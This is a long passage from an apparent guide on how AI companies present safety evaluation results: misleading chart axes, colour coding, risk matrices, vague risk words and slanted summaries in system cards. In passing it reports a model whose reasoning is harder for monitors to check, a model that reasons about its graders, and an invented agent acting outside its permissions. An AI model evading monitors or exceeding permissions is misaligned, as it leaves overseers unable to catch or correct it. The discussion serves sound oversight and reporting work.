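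OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the corrected announcement, fits this reading because it describes GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an explanation that also fits, saying that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars and another had wrong numbers. Someone who glanced at the deception chart would have formed the right impression, but someone who copied its number into a memo would have recorded the wrong one. The coding chart had the correct numbers, but its bars would have misled anyone who only glanced at it.

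Altman told users that staff "were working late and were very tired", as VentureBeat reported, and that a lot of a livestream comes together in its last hours. Release reports come together under similar pressure, so any checks have to be quick. Five would have covered these charts:

1. Within each panel, the larger number must have the taller bar. Both charts fail.
2. The heights must be in proportion to the labels. Since 69.1 is 2.2 times 30.8, o3's bar should have been more than twice as tall as GPT-4o's.
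3. Every label must match the results file. The first two checks reveal a mismatch but not which side is wrong. A designer who noticed the odd deception chart and stretched GPT-5's bar to 50% would have produced a tidy picture of a false result.
4. The chart must support the claim beside it. Nobody should present a model as less deceptive in front of a slide that gives it the higher deception rate.
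5. Every model on the chart must have taken the same test.

The fifth check matters because OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on only 477 of the 500 tasks, a subset it had validated on its own systems. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, or about 357 tasks solved. Depending on the 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set could be from 71.4% to 76.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, so readers could not tell from the chart which model was better. The note about the 477 tasks appeared only with the corrected charts, according to PC Gamer.

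A company can prevent most of these errors by having software draw each chart directly from the results file. But *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* warns that automatic axis rescaling can make a chart visually misleading even when its labels are accurate.

### What a shortened axis does to readers

If a bar chart of two scores, 80 and 90, starts at 70 instead of zero, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, though its score is only an eighth higher. A Fox News chart did the same with a tax rate that rose by 4.6 points, or about 13%, making the new rate look six times as high.

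Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, tested how much starting the y-axis above zero changes people's judgement. Forty people saw simple bar and line charts with axes starting at 0, 25 or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting at 50% raised it further. The effect was about the same for lines as for bars, which counts against the common advice that only bar charts need to start at zero.

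Their other two experiments tested remedies. In one, 32 people saw bars with a visible break near the bottom, or bars that faded out there, to show that part of the axis was missing. Neither design reliably reduced the exaggeration. In the other, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating how severe the change seemed. They estimated the change about equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as more severe when the axis started higher. A company therefore cannot defend a shortened axis by pointing out that the numbers are printed on it.

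In the five studies in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019), 83.5% of participants saw larger differences when the axis was shortened. The effect persisted even after an explanation of how such axes mislead. PhD students were susceptible too. Those in quantitative fields were slightly less susceptible than those in the humanities, but only when they had not been warned.

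*Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a study of young adults in vocational education, suggests one reason disclosure does so little. Many students noticed that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One just read out the scale, from 250 to 550 in steps of 50. Only a few compared the heights of the bars with the values.

Showing readers an accurate version of a misleading chart works better than warning them about it. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues tested four kinds of correction on 441 Americans who had seen bar charts with truncated axes. All four helped, and the accurate chart helped most. Some of the benefit remained a week later.

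*Misleading graphs in context*, however, found in a randomised experiment with a representative American sample that the story around a line chart influenced people's decisions more than the axis did. The axis changed their estimates of percentages, mainly among people who were bad at reading charts. Correll and colleagues, who gave their participants almost no context, expect specialists to have their own sense of what counts as a large change. An executive who knows that a limit is 200 failures in 10,000 can compare a bar with that limit as well as with the bar next to it. Executives won't remember 40 limits, which is a reason to draw each one on its chart.

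### Anthropic's audit charts

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 charts the results of Anthropic's automated audit on a scale from 1 to 10, and its captions state that the vertical axis is "truncated below the maximum score of 10 in many cases". Cutting off the top of the axis, rather than the bottom, keeps the bars or points in proportion, measured from the lowest possible score, but makes every gap between models take up more of the page. If a panel ran from 1 to 2, a gap of 0.2 would fill a fifth of its height, compared with about 2% on the full scale.

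The experiments on shortened axes mostly removed the bottom of the axis, so they don't directly show how readers respond to these charts. They do suggest that the caption offers little protection, because clearer signals made little difference. The words "in many cases" also mean that panels with different ranges can sit side by side, and a reader comparing them may take a trivial gap on one behaviour for a larger problem than a serious gap on another.

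Anthropic still has a good reason to cut these axes, because most of the averages are close to 1 and nearly every model would look the same on a full scale. Anthropic could keep the close-up view and reduce the risk of misreading by printing the range on each panel, using one range for every behaviour in a group, and putting a small full-scale chart beside the close-up. The small chart would serve the same purpose as the accurate chart that Wijnker and colleagues showed their participants.

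### When cutting is defensible

Showing the full range can mislead too. In five experiments reported in *Graph Construction* (Witt, 2019), college students judged whether charts showed no effect or a small, medium or big one. (The article reports 57 students, but its table of experiments adds up to 71.) About half of the effects were absent or small. With an axis from 0 to 100, the students judged 86% of them to be absent or small. With the tightest possible axis, they called 49% of the effects big, although at most about a third were.

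Students did best when the axis covered one to two standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. Witt recommends an axis range of about 1.5 standard deviations for fields that already use them to judge whether an effect is large. Few people judge attack success rates that way, so the useful part of the advice for a safety report is its aim of making large differences look large and small ones look small. Someone has to decide what counts as large before drawing the chart.

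Cutting the axis is easiest to defend where zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures that starts at 0°F, which makes a century of warming look almost flat. Cutting is also reasonable where readers care about distance from a value other than zero, such as an expected level or a limit.

The effect of shortening an axis also depends on the reader's task. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, asked people to judge either the difference between two bars or the percentage change from one to the other. Shortening the axis did not harm judgements of the difference, but it was very likely to harm comparisons of percentage change if it reversed which change looked bigger.

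In an invented example of such a reversal, successful hacking attempts rise from 60 to 90 per 1,000 between two models (50%), and successful fraud attempts rise from 40 to 56 (40%). If the axis starts at 20, the visible part of the hacking bars grows from 40 to 70 (75%) and that of the fraud bars from 20 to 36 (80%), so fraud appears to be growing faster. With these numbers, the order flips when the axis starts above about 17.

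It is often best to choose a measure that can be charted without cutting the axis. On an axis from 0 to 100, the claude.ai scores of 98.51% for Fable 5 and 98.79% for Opus 4.8 make two bars that look identical. On an axis from 98 to 99, Opus 4.8's bar is about 55% taller than Fable 5's. If the company instead charts harmful responses per 10,000, which are 149 for Fable 5 and 121 for Opus 4.8, an axis from 0 to 250 shows both clearly and leaves room for a line at the invented limit of 200.

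Some charts will still need a shorter axis range, such as a line chart of a score that stays between 90 and 95 for a year. The company should then use points or a line, because readers tend to compare the heights of bars as proportions. It should also fix the range before the results arrive, for the same reason it fixes thresholds early. A team that picks the range afterwards can make any difference look as large or as small as it likes.

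### Two close bars, with intervals

When a test has few cases, drawing the margin of error on a chart as an interval can completely change how readers interpret the result. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Mythos 5 in 40 coding scenarios, 200 times each. At least one attack worked in 8 scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 with them.

Two plain bars for these results would make the safeguards look harmful, since the bar with safeguards would be 38% taller. If the 40 scenarios stand for a larger set of similar ones, the usual 95% intervals run from about 10% to 35% of scenarios without the safeguards, and from about 16% to 43% with them. Adding these intervals to the chart would show that they overlap heavily, which gives a reader little reason to prefer either setting. Anthropic's own test, which compares the same scenarios with and without safeguards, also found no difference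 distinguishable from chance.

However, the number of successful attacks fell from about 36 of the 8,000 attempts (0.45%) to about 33 (0.41%). Anthropic explains in a footnote that the extra scenarios had each gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Readers need that footnote to interpret the result, and an executive who sees only a chart of scenarios will miss it.

Readers can also wrongly assume that overlapping intervals mean there is no real difference. Suppose one model gives 150 harmful responses per 10,000 and another gives 120, each with a 95% margin of 20. The intervals, 130 to 170 and 100 to 140, overlap. But the margin on the difference, calculated as for the claude.ai scores, is about 28, which is smaller than the gap of 30, so the difference is probably real. When a decision depends on the comparison, the company should chart the difference itself, here 30 with an interval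 from 2 to 58, so that readers only have to check whether the interval includes zero.

Charts of averages need more care than charts of counts. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites research in which one in five people took the end of a bar showing an average to be the highest value in the data. Even people who avoid that mistake tend to think a value inside the bar is more likely than one equally far above the average. Flynn and Li report that this bias can influence decisions, and that showing the average as a dot instead of a bar avoids it.

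In a safety audit, a chart that plots the average score as a dot can dangerously hide the worst sessions. Across the roughly 2,900 sessions in Anthropic's audit of a model, an average of 1.3 could mean that nearly every session scored 1 or 2, or that 97 sessions had the worst possible score of 10 and 2,803 had a perfect 1. An interval won't help most readers tell these cases apart, because it shows uncertainty about the average, not how bad the worst sessions were. The company should print the number of sessions above a serious score, such as 7, beside the dot.

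### Colour in control rooms

Early computer displays for industrial plants often used as many bright colours as the screen allowed. ISA-101, the American standard for control room displays, first issued in 2015, reflects a more restrained practice, in which designers draw equipment in its normal state in greys and other muted colours and keep strong colours for abnormal conditions. An operator can find one red symbol almost at once on a mostly grey screen, but it is harder to find when every healthy pump is bright green.

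The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guidelines called NUREG-0700 to review the displays in nuclear power stations. Under these guidelines, each colour should have one meaning, and designers should back up any colour code with a second cue, such as a shape, a position or a word. In many American power stations, a red light traditionally means that a pump is running or a valve is open, and a green light means that the pump has stopped or the valve is closed. If the same panel also uses red for danger, an operator has to work out which meaning applies.

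Safety dashboards tend to break the rules about muted colours and single meanings. In the earlier worked example of 40 results, one blocked the release and three needed written answers. A typical dashboard would show those four in red and amber among 36 green boxes. A dashboard that followed control room practice would show the 36 in grey, so the executive would notice the four immediately.

A grey box labelled "within limit" can show that a test ran and the model passed. The label is more exact than the colour green, though executives may miss the reassurance green gives them. Green also suggests more safety than most tests can establish. After 2,000 failed attempts to break a safeguard, for example, evaluators can accurately say only that nobody has broken it yet. Missing or unfinished tests need their own mark, such as diagonal stripes, because a plain grey box would look like a pass.

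Charts of several models usually give each model its own colour. If Opus 4.8 is orange on page 40 and orange means "needs a written answer" on page 2, some readers will connect the two. The company can avoid this by using one set of colours for models, such as blues and purples, and reserving the warning colours for warnings.

The second cue is necessary partly because about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have red-green colour blindness. The rates are lower in many other populations. At the northern European rates, a committee of five men and five women has about a 36% chance of including at least one affected person, and a committee of ten men has about a 57% chance. People also print reports in black and white. A designer can test for both problems by printing the page in greyscale and checking whether every status is still clear.

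### A colour experiment with arteries

A badly chosen colour scale can mislead every reader, not only the minority who confuse red and green. *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin et al., 2011) tested displays of the stress that flowing blood puts on artery walls. People with medical training had to find the areas of low stress, which is linked to heart disease.

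| Display | Low-stress areas found |
|---|---|
| Three-dimensional arteries, rainbow colours | 39% |
| Flat diagram, rainbow colours | 62% |
| Flat diagram, scale from black to red | 91% |

Flattening the picture accounted for the first 23 points of the experiment's rise from 39% to 91%, and changing the colours accounted for the other 29, though reports sometimes credit colour with the whole rise. Twenty-nine points is a very large effect for a change that added no data. A rainbow has no natural order from low to high, so viewers have to keep consulting the key. It also has sharp boundaries, for instance around yellow, which can look like boundaries in the data.

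The closest equivalent in a safety report is a heat map, a table that colours each cell by its value. It might show failure rates for five models across 16 policy areas. The experiment supports using one colour that darkens as the failure rate rises. It supports the control room rules only indirectly, because its participants searched a continuous scale for low values rather than responding to a few fixed warning states. ISA-101 and NUREG-0700 are based more on engineering experience and general research on attention than on trials with committees.

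### Red, amber and green ratings

Many organisations reduce a risk to one colour with a risk matrix, a grid of cells coloured green, amber or red, usually, with probability on one side and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that they can put risks in the wrong order.

The simplest risk grid has two rows and two columns. Probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5, and a loss of 1 is the worst under consideration. A risk is low if both values are under the cut-off, medium if only one is over it, and high if both are. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss, which is the average loss if the same situation occurred many times.

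| | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low (green) | 0.20 |
| Risk B | 0.55 | 0.30 | Medium (amber) | 0.17 |

Risk B gets the more serious colour because its probability is just over the line. Risk A is just under both lines, but its colour doesn't show how close it is to them. Someone who deals with risks in order of colour will start with Risk B, even though it is the smaller risk.

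The grid also gives very different risks the same colour. A risk with a probability and a loss of 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.24, and one with a probability and a loss of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.0001, about 2,400 times smaller, but both are green. Medium risks can have any expected loss from almost zero to almost 0.5, so they overlap with all of the low category and part of the high one. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

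A risk matrix gives its worst results when more likely events do less damage. Suppose that, for every risk on a list, probability and loss add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.35 is green, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.15 is amber, with an expected loss of only 0.09. Every green risk on this list has a higher expected loss than every amber one, with the dividing line at 0.125. Ranking these risks at random would be more accurate, and Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless".

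AI risks often roughly follow this pattern. A model may flatter users every day and do slight harm each time, while serious help with a weapon is very unlikely but could kill thousands of people. Real risks won't fall exactly on a line, so the colours will seldom be wrong every time. But a company has no reason to expect the random mixture of risks for which a matrix works best.

Nobody knows whether the probability of a rare AI disaster is 0.45 or 0.55, so it hardly matters that the matrix reverses Risks A and B, at 0.20 and 0.17. But rough estimates don't excuse giving the same colour to risks that differ by a factor of 2,400. A five-by-five grid reduces these errors without removing them, and it requires more judgements that nobody can make reliably. Cox points out that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need interpreting.

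Expected loss is also an imperfect standard, because a board may reasonably worry more about one irreversible catastrophe than about many small harms with the same total. The matrix doesn't capture that preference, since its colours depend on where someone drew the boundaries between them. A company that cares most about irreversible harm should write that priority into the rule, as the worked example did.

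### What coloured ratings still do well

Colour is good at directing attention. When an executive has 40 results to read, a red mark on the one that blocks the release will lead them to it faster than a number would. Colour also makes changes easy to spot. If the result for actions outside the agent's permissions was grey for three releases and is red in the fourth, even a reader without statistical training can see the change and ask what happened.

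Colour ratings work best when each colour stands for an action that the company has agreed in advance. Red then means that the result blocks the release, and amber means that a named person must reply in writing. This avoids most of Cox's objections, because the colour shows which side of a limit a measured result is on rather than combining two guesses into one rating. Making a matrix can also help a team before it has any measurements. If two experts put the same risk in different cells, they have found a disagreement to discuss, and the discussion may be more useful than the finished matrix.

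Even a good rating hides how close a result is to its limit. With a limit of 200 harmful responses in 10,000, results of 20 and 199 are both grey, and a result of 201 is red. Executives also like to count colours, and "36 grey, one red" sounds like a strong result even if the red one is an agent that ignores its permissions. Both problems are smaller if the number, the limit and the required action stay beside the colour. For the result that blocked the release in the worked example, the dashboard could show a red triangle followed by this line:

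> The agent acted outside its permissions in 4 of 1,000 tasks, which is over the limit of 1 and blocks release. The head of training is to fix the problem and retest.

A colour-blind reader gets the warning from the triangle and the first two words. If copying the line into an email removes the colour and the triangle, the recipient still learns what happened and who has to act.

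## Writing the summary and its risk words

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, including a two-page executive summary, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. At two minutes a page, the whole card would take more than ten hours to read. Mowshowitz (2026), who has reviewed many system cards, explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks "exactly the way you would expect", and that the review leaves such material out where possible. An executive with a free hour will probably read the summary, so a finding that appears only in the other 317 pages is unlikely to affect the decision.

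### How long the reports and their summaries are

Other recent documents are shorter, but few executives would read one in an evening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's contents list shows that the summary of findings starts on page 9 and the next part starts on page 13.

| Document | Full length | Summary |
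|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, June 2026 | 319 pages | 2 pages |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | 186 pages | About 4 pages |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | More than 200 pages | About 3 pages |
| GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | More than 70 pages | About 2 pages |

The summaries differ more in form than in length. Anthropic's cards have a paragraph on each topic, in roughly the order of the chapters. The June summary therefore divides its space differently than an executive would, with one paragraph of about 170 words on misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons together, and another of about 100 words on whether the model seems content.

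OpenAI summarises GPT-6 Astra in seven numbered points, each opening with a sentence that states the finding. The fifth opens with the finding that the model's "monitorability has decreased", which means that monitors reading its written reasoning are more likely to miss bad behaviour. Someone who skims only the opening sentences will still learn of this setback. Anthropic's June summary instead puts the worse results on suicide and self-harm partway through a paragraph that opens by describing the models as similar to earlier ones.

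OpenAI's version has weaknesses too. It lists the setback fifth, after a point about better alignment that the setback partly undermines, because a model that can evade its monitors is harder to check. The alignment point had no caveat in the overview published on launch day, but in the revised card it ends by referring readers to the limits of the tests. OpenAI still puts the overview near the front, straight after the change log in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

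In November 2025, Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The card had a table showing whether the model had reached each dangerous capability level, and Google put the evidence in a separate report. A table like this is quick to read but leaves little room for doubts about a result.

### "Low", then "very low", then "low" again

Anthropic's June card originally rated alignment risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in the chapter that assessed it. Alignment risk is the risk that the model's own misaligned actions lead to serious harm. Anthropic corrected several small errors two days after publication but missed this one. It changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after publication.

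A careful editor could have caught the mistake from the sentence itself. Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" low, but its assessments of the two previous models had been "very low".

The assessment itself later changed. In July, Anthropic relied on Fable 5's "very low" rating when it judged Claude Opus 5. It raised the rating to "low" in the August risk report, and in the September card for Fable 5.1 it said it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it.

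An executive who compared the September file with a saved copy of the original June file would find the word "low" in both and conclude that nothing had changed, while one who compared it with the July card would see an improvement that never happened. The error was one missing word, but that word contained most of the summary's information about the risk.

Even the corrected summary omits part of the judgement in the body of the card, where Anthropic rates the risk as very low "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summary mentions that opening Fable 5 to everyone creates new ways for harm to arise, but not that the risk had already risen. The description of the harm also varies, from "significantly harmful outcomes" in the June chapter to "catastrophic harm" in the September summary. Anthropic may mean the same thing by both, but a low risk of significant harm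 would be more reassuring, because it also covers harms short of catastrophe.

Neither the summaries nor the June chapter on alignment risk define "low" or "very low". The August risk report has a section of definitions for this threat, starting on page 22, but anyone reading a summary in another document would have to look it up. Anthropic also qualifies its ratings in ways that are hard to rank. In its February 2026 risk report, it rated misalignment risk "Very low but not negligible", and a reader cannot tell whether the plain "very low" of June was meant to be lower.

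### How people read probability words

People who write a report together may mean different things by the same risk word. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack, while a State Department official had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the estimate what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

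Readers can still misread risk words when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, gives each of its probability terms a range. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probabilities were intended in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers varied widely, were much closer to 50% than the panel meant, and depended partly on their views about climate change. Letting people consult the panel's conversion table helped little.

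When the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", people distinguished the terms more clearly and interpreted them closer to their intended meanings, whatever their politics. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Definitions on page 22 of a company's report resemble the conversion table, so they will probably do little for people who read only the summary.

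Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) compared how 120 patients taking statins interpreted words and numbers for the risk of side effects. Some read that pancreatitis was "rare", which under European guidelines means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and others read that it affected 0.04% of patients. On average, the first group put the chance at 18% and the second at 2.1%, which was still about 50 times too high.

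These participants were patients and members of the public, and executives at an AI company may be better with probabilities. But Kent's colleagues were professionals, and even official scales differ. "Very unlikely" in a climate report can mean 9%, while a "very rare" side effect in Europe affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Approving a release would be reckless if a "very low" risk meant 9%, but many people would accept the risk if it meant less than 1 in 10,000.

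The same executive may also compare ratings that measure different things. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology. Those ratings describe what the model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the harm the company expects after safeguards. Someone who compares them directly will think OpenAI's model is far more dangerous, although the two companies could judge the remaining risk to be the same.

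### Whether to put a number on it

A wide probability range would show the uncertainty that a single risk word hides. Anthropic could reasonably reply that nobody can count catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so any number would suggest knowledge Anthropic does not have. That is a good argument against writing "0.3%", but a weaker one against a wide range.

Evaluators already give ranges for quantities that depend heavily on judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. Readers can see that the decision is close if the summary gives both the estimated range and the threshold, but not if it only says "low".

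A risk rating alone can leave out how close a model is to a warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating in February 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a model can reach a warning level while the chance of catastrophe is still small. A summary therefore needs to state both the rating and where the models stand relative to the threshold.

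If experts at the company cannot agree even on a wide range, they can define each word by the action the company must take. In an invented scale, "very low" might mean that the company releases the model with its usual monitoring, "low" that the board must see the reasons before release, and "moderate" that the company does not release the model. The earlier sections recommended the same for priority levels and colours. With such a scale, an executive who saw the change from "very low" to "low" in August would have known what had to happen next.

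In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the broader complaint that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or prove false. A defined rating would be a small step towards such claims, because outsiders could dispute a range such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 much more easily than the word "low".

### Slanted summaries

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Medical researchers call wording "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. A common method is to pass over a disappointing main result and lead with a better one that the trial was not designed to test.

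Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of slanted conclusions in a randomised trial. They took published abstracts with slanted conclusions from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote each one without the slant. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one version or the other. Those who read the slanted version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35).

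The slant therefore influenced experts, but the effect was modest and could have been close to zero. The same clinicians also rated the slanted trials as less rigorous, so they had noticed something wrong. In a later trial with 567 clinicians, Shinohara and colleagues (2017) found that overstated conclusions had almost no effect on how beneficial a treatment seemed. The two trials suggest that experts can often resist a slant when the same abstract includes the numbers. A slant in a safety summary is riskier because the numbers that would expose it are often a hundred pages away.

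One sentence in the June summary has this problem. Anthropic wrote that METR's tests were "consistent with this conclusion", meaning the conclusion that Mythos 5 is well below Anthropic's human engineers and improving at the expected rate. That is true, and METR called its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But METR had given the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of its ability, and had not found it. METR believed the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. These details are on page 51, so an executive who read only the summary would think an outside body had checked and confirmed the conclusion.

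Anthropic writes in the summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological weapons, but it omits a more serious risk. On page 18, it adds that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to those abilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic did not think that states were making this a priority, or that the danger was greater than with other models on the market. Even so, a person deciding whether to release the model should not have to read to page 18 to learn about this risk.

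### The Columbia slide

A well-known case of a buried limitation is NASA's analysis of the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which relied on tests with smaller pieces of foam. They presented the results to a manager on 24 January. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

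One slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that Crater had predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than the tests had produced, so its estimates for Columbia were probably on the safe side. But according to the bottom of the slide, the flight conditions were "significantly outside of test database". The last line gave the volume of the foam on the tank as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test piece as 3, which makes the foam 640 times as large.

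The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed the slide in its report with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in information design, who pointed out that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times without stating an amount. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide "and not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". It also criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical papers.

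The board's own account gives reasons to doubt that the slide mattered much. Two days before the briefing, managers had stopped the engineers' efforts to get pictures of the wing. Shuttles had survived foam strikes before, and many people at NASA had come to see such strikes as a maintenance problem. The committee in charge of the mission heard a short spoken summary instead of seeing the slides. The slide was about tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

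A better slide might therefore have changed nothing. The case is good evidence that a decisive limitation can be plainly visible and still have no effect, but it does little to show that layout caused the accident. The spoken summary had much the same fault. The manager who gave it mentioned a lot of uncertainty, then reported that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and the committee moved on.

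The heading should have stated the limitation: "The foam was 640 times larger than our test piece, so we cannot rule out serious damage." METR was in a similar position with Mythos 5, because its tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's ability.

### A procedure for writing the summary

The following order puts the material that could change the decision first.

1. State the decision, including which product is to go to whom. "Release Fable 5 to everyone" and "give Mythos 5 to trusted partners" are separate decisions that rest on different evidence.
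2. Give the findings against going ahead, starting with the most serious. Any result that blocks the release or requires a written answer belongs here.
3. List what got worse since the last model, each in a sentence of its own. OpenAI's fifth point is a good pattern.
4. State what nobody tested and what the tests could not settle. If an outside evaluator expressed doubts, put them next to the evaluator's conclusion.
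5. Give the rating with its definition in the same sentence, followed by the previous rating, the reason for any change and the main evidence for it. Favourable results go here.
6. Name the result or event that would change the rating.

Developers most often neglect the sixth step. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, an executive who sees that the figure has nearly doubled cannot tell whether another doubling would cross the threshold.

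Someone who does not depend on the launch should write the summary. Each rating in it should come automatically from the same record as the matching rating in the body, which would have prevented the June error.

### One paragraph, rewritten

The paragraph in Anthropic's June summary that covers catastrophic risks opens by calling Mythos 5 the most capable model the company has trained. It then gives the alignment rating, the conclusion on automated research with METR's support, and the conclusions on weapons. With the facts from the body of the card and the order above, it could read:

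> Anthropic must decide whether to release Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners.
>
> Without safeguards, the model can probably speed up an expert team developing a new biological weapon and improve its chances. A sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model in that form. Anthropic does not think that states are making this a priority. The company also treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so Fable 5 needs classifiers that block such requests.
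>
> Mythos 5 is slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, and it reasons about graders more than earlier models did.
>
> METR could not find the upper limit of the model's ability to do AI research. It thinks the model probably cannot fully automate projects lasting several weeks, and would need more time, tests and information to be confident. Anthropic's staff have used the model extensively and do not think it is close to replacing senior researchers.
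>
> The risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions is very low [definition], but higher than before Mythos Preview. The risk from new biological and chemical weapons is low [definition], higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.
>
> Anthropic would change its conclusion on automated research if AI doubled the pace of its progress and kept it there. [Findings that would change the two ratings.]

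This version is about 50% longer than the original, but an executive can still read it in two minutes. Only Anthropic can fill in the brackets. If a company finds them hard to fill in, its staff may not agree on what they have signed.

The new version is deliberately slanted toward caution and opens with reasons to hesitate. The people asking for approval have every reason to argue for release, and usually the time to do it, but nobody has the same incentive to raise the finding on page 18. An executive who reads the new version and still approves the release will at least know the main danger.

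### Would a better summary make executives overconfident?

The more complete a summary seems, the less reason an executive has to open the full report. Two dense pages summarising a 319-page card were unlikely to feel complete, but six clear paragraphs might. The Columbia board's criticism of slides supports this worry. The board saw that explanations were lost as information moved up an organisation, and it wanted engineers to write technical papers instead of slides.

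Yet withholding a good summary would not make executives read the card. They would read a bad summary or ask a colleague for the gist, as the committee at NASA did. It is more realistic to require them to read a small part of the full report. The summary should give a page reference for each finding against release, and the person who approves the release should read those pages and record that they did. For the paragraph above, those pages are the assessment of biological risk and METR's statement, a few pages in total.

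Someone also has to read everything, and outside reviewers can do this where executives cannot, although they depend on what the company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. If an executive relies on such a review, the summary should include the reviewers' description of it alongside their verdict.

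A fixed page limit can bring the problem back. If a company allows two pages and a model has three pages of serious findings, the author will have to cut some or shrink them into phrases such as "some regressions". The limit should apply only to favourable results, which can go in the body without much harm.

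## Keeping monitoring alerts credible after release

An executive who reads a release report has to make a decision and usually has days to make it, while an engineer who watches a monitoring dashboard has other work to do and on most days sees nothing that needs a response. A model stays unreleased until somebody approves it, but once it is public it keeps running until somebody intervenes, so an unanswered alert has the same result as no alert.

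False alarms also do more harm on a dashboard than in a release report. A mistaken finding in a report may waste a meeting, but people who watch a dashboard judge each new alert partly by the ones before it. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to warnings more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many that were false or needed no action. Much of the evidence about it comes from hospitals.

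### A month of alarms in intensive care

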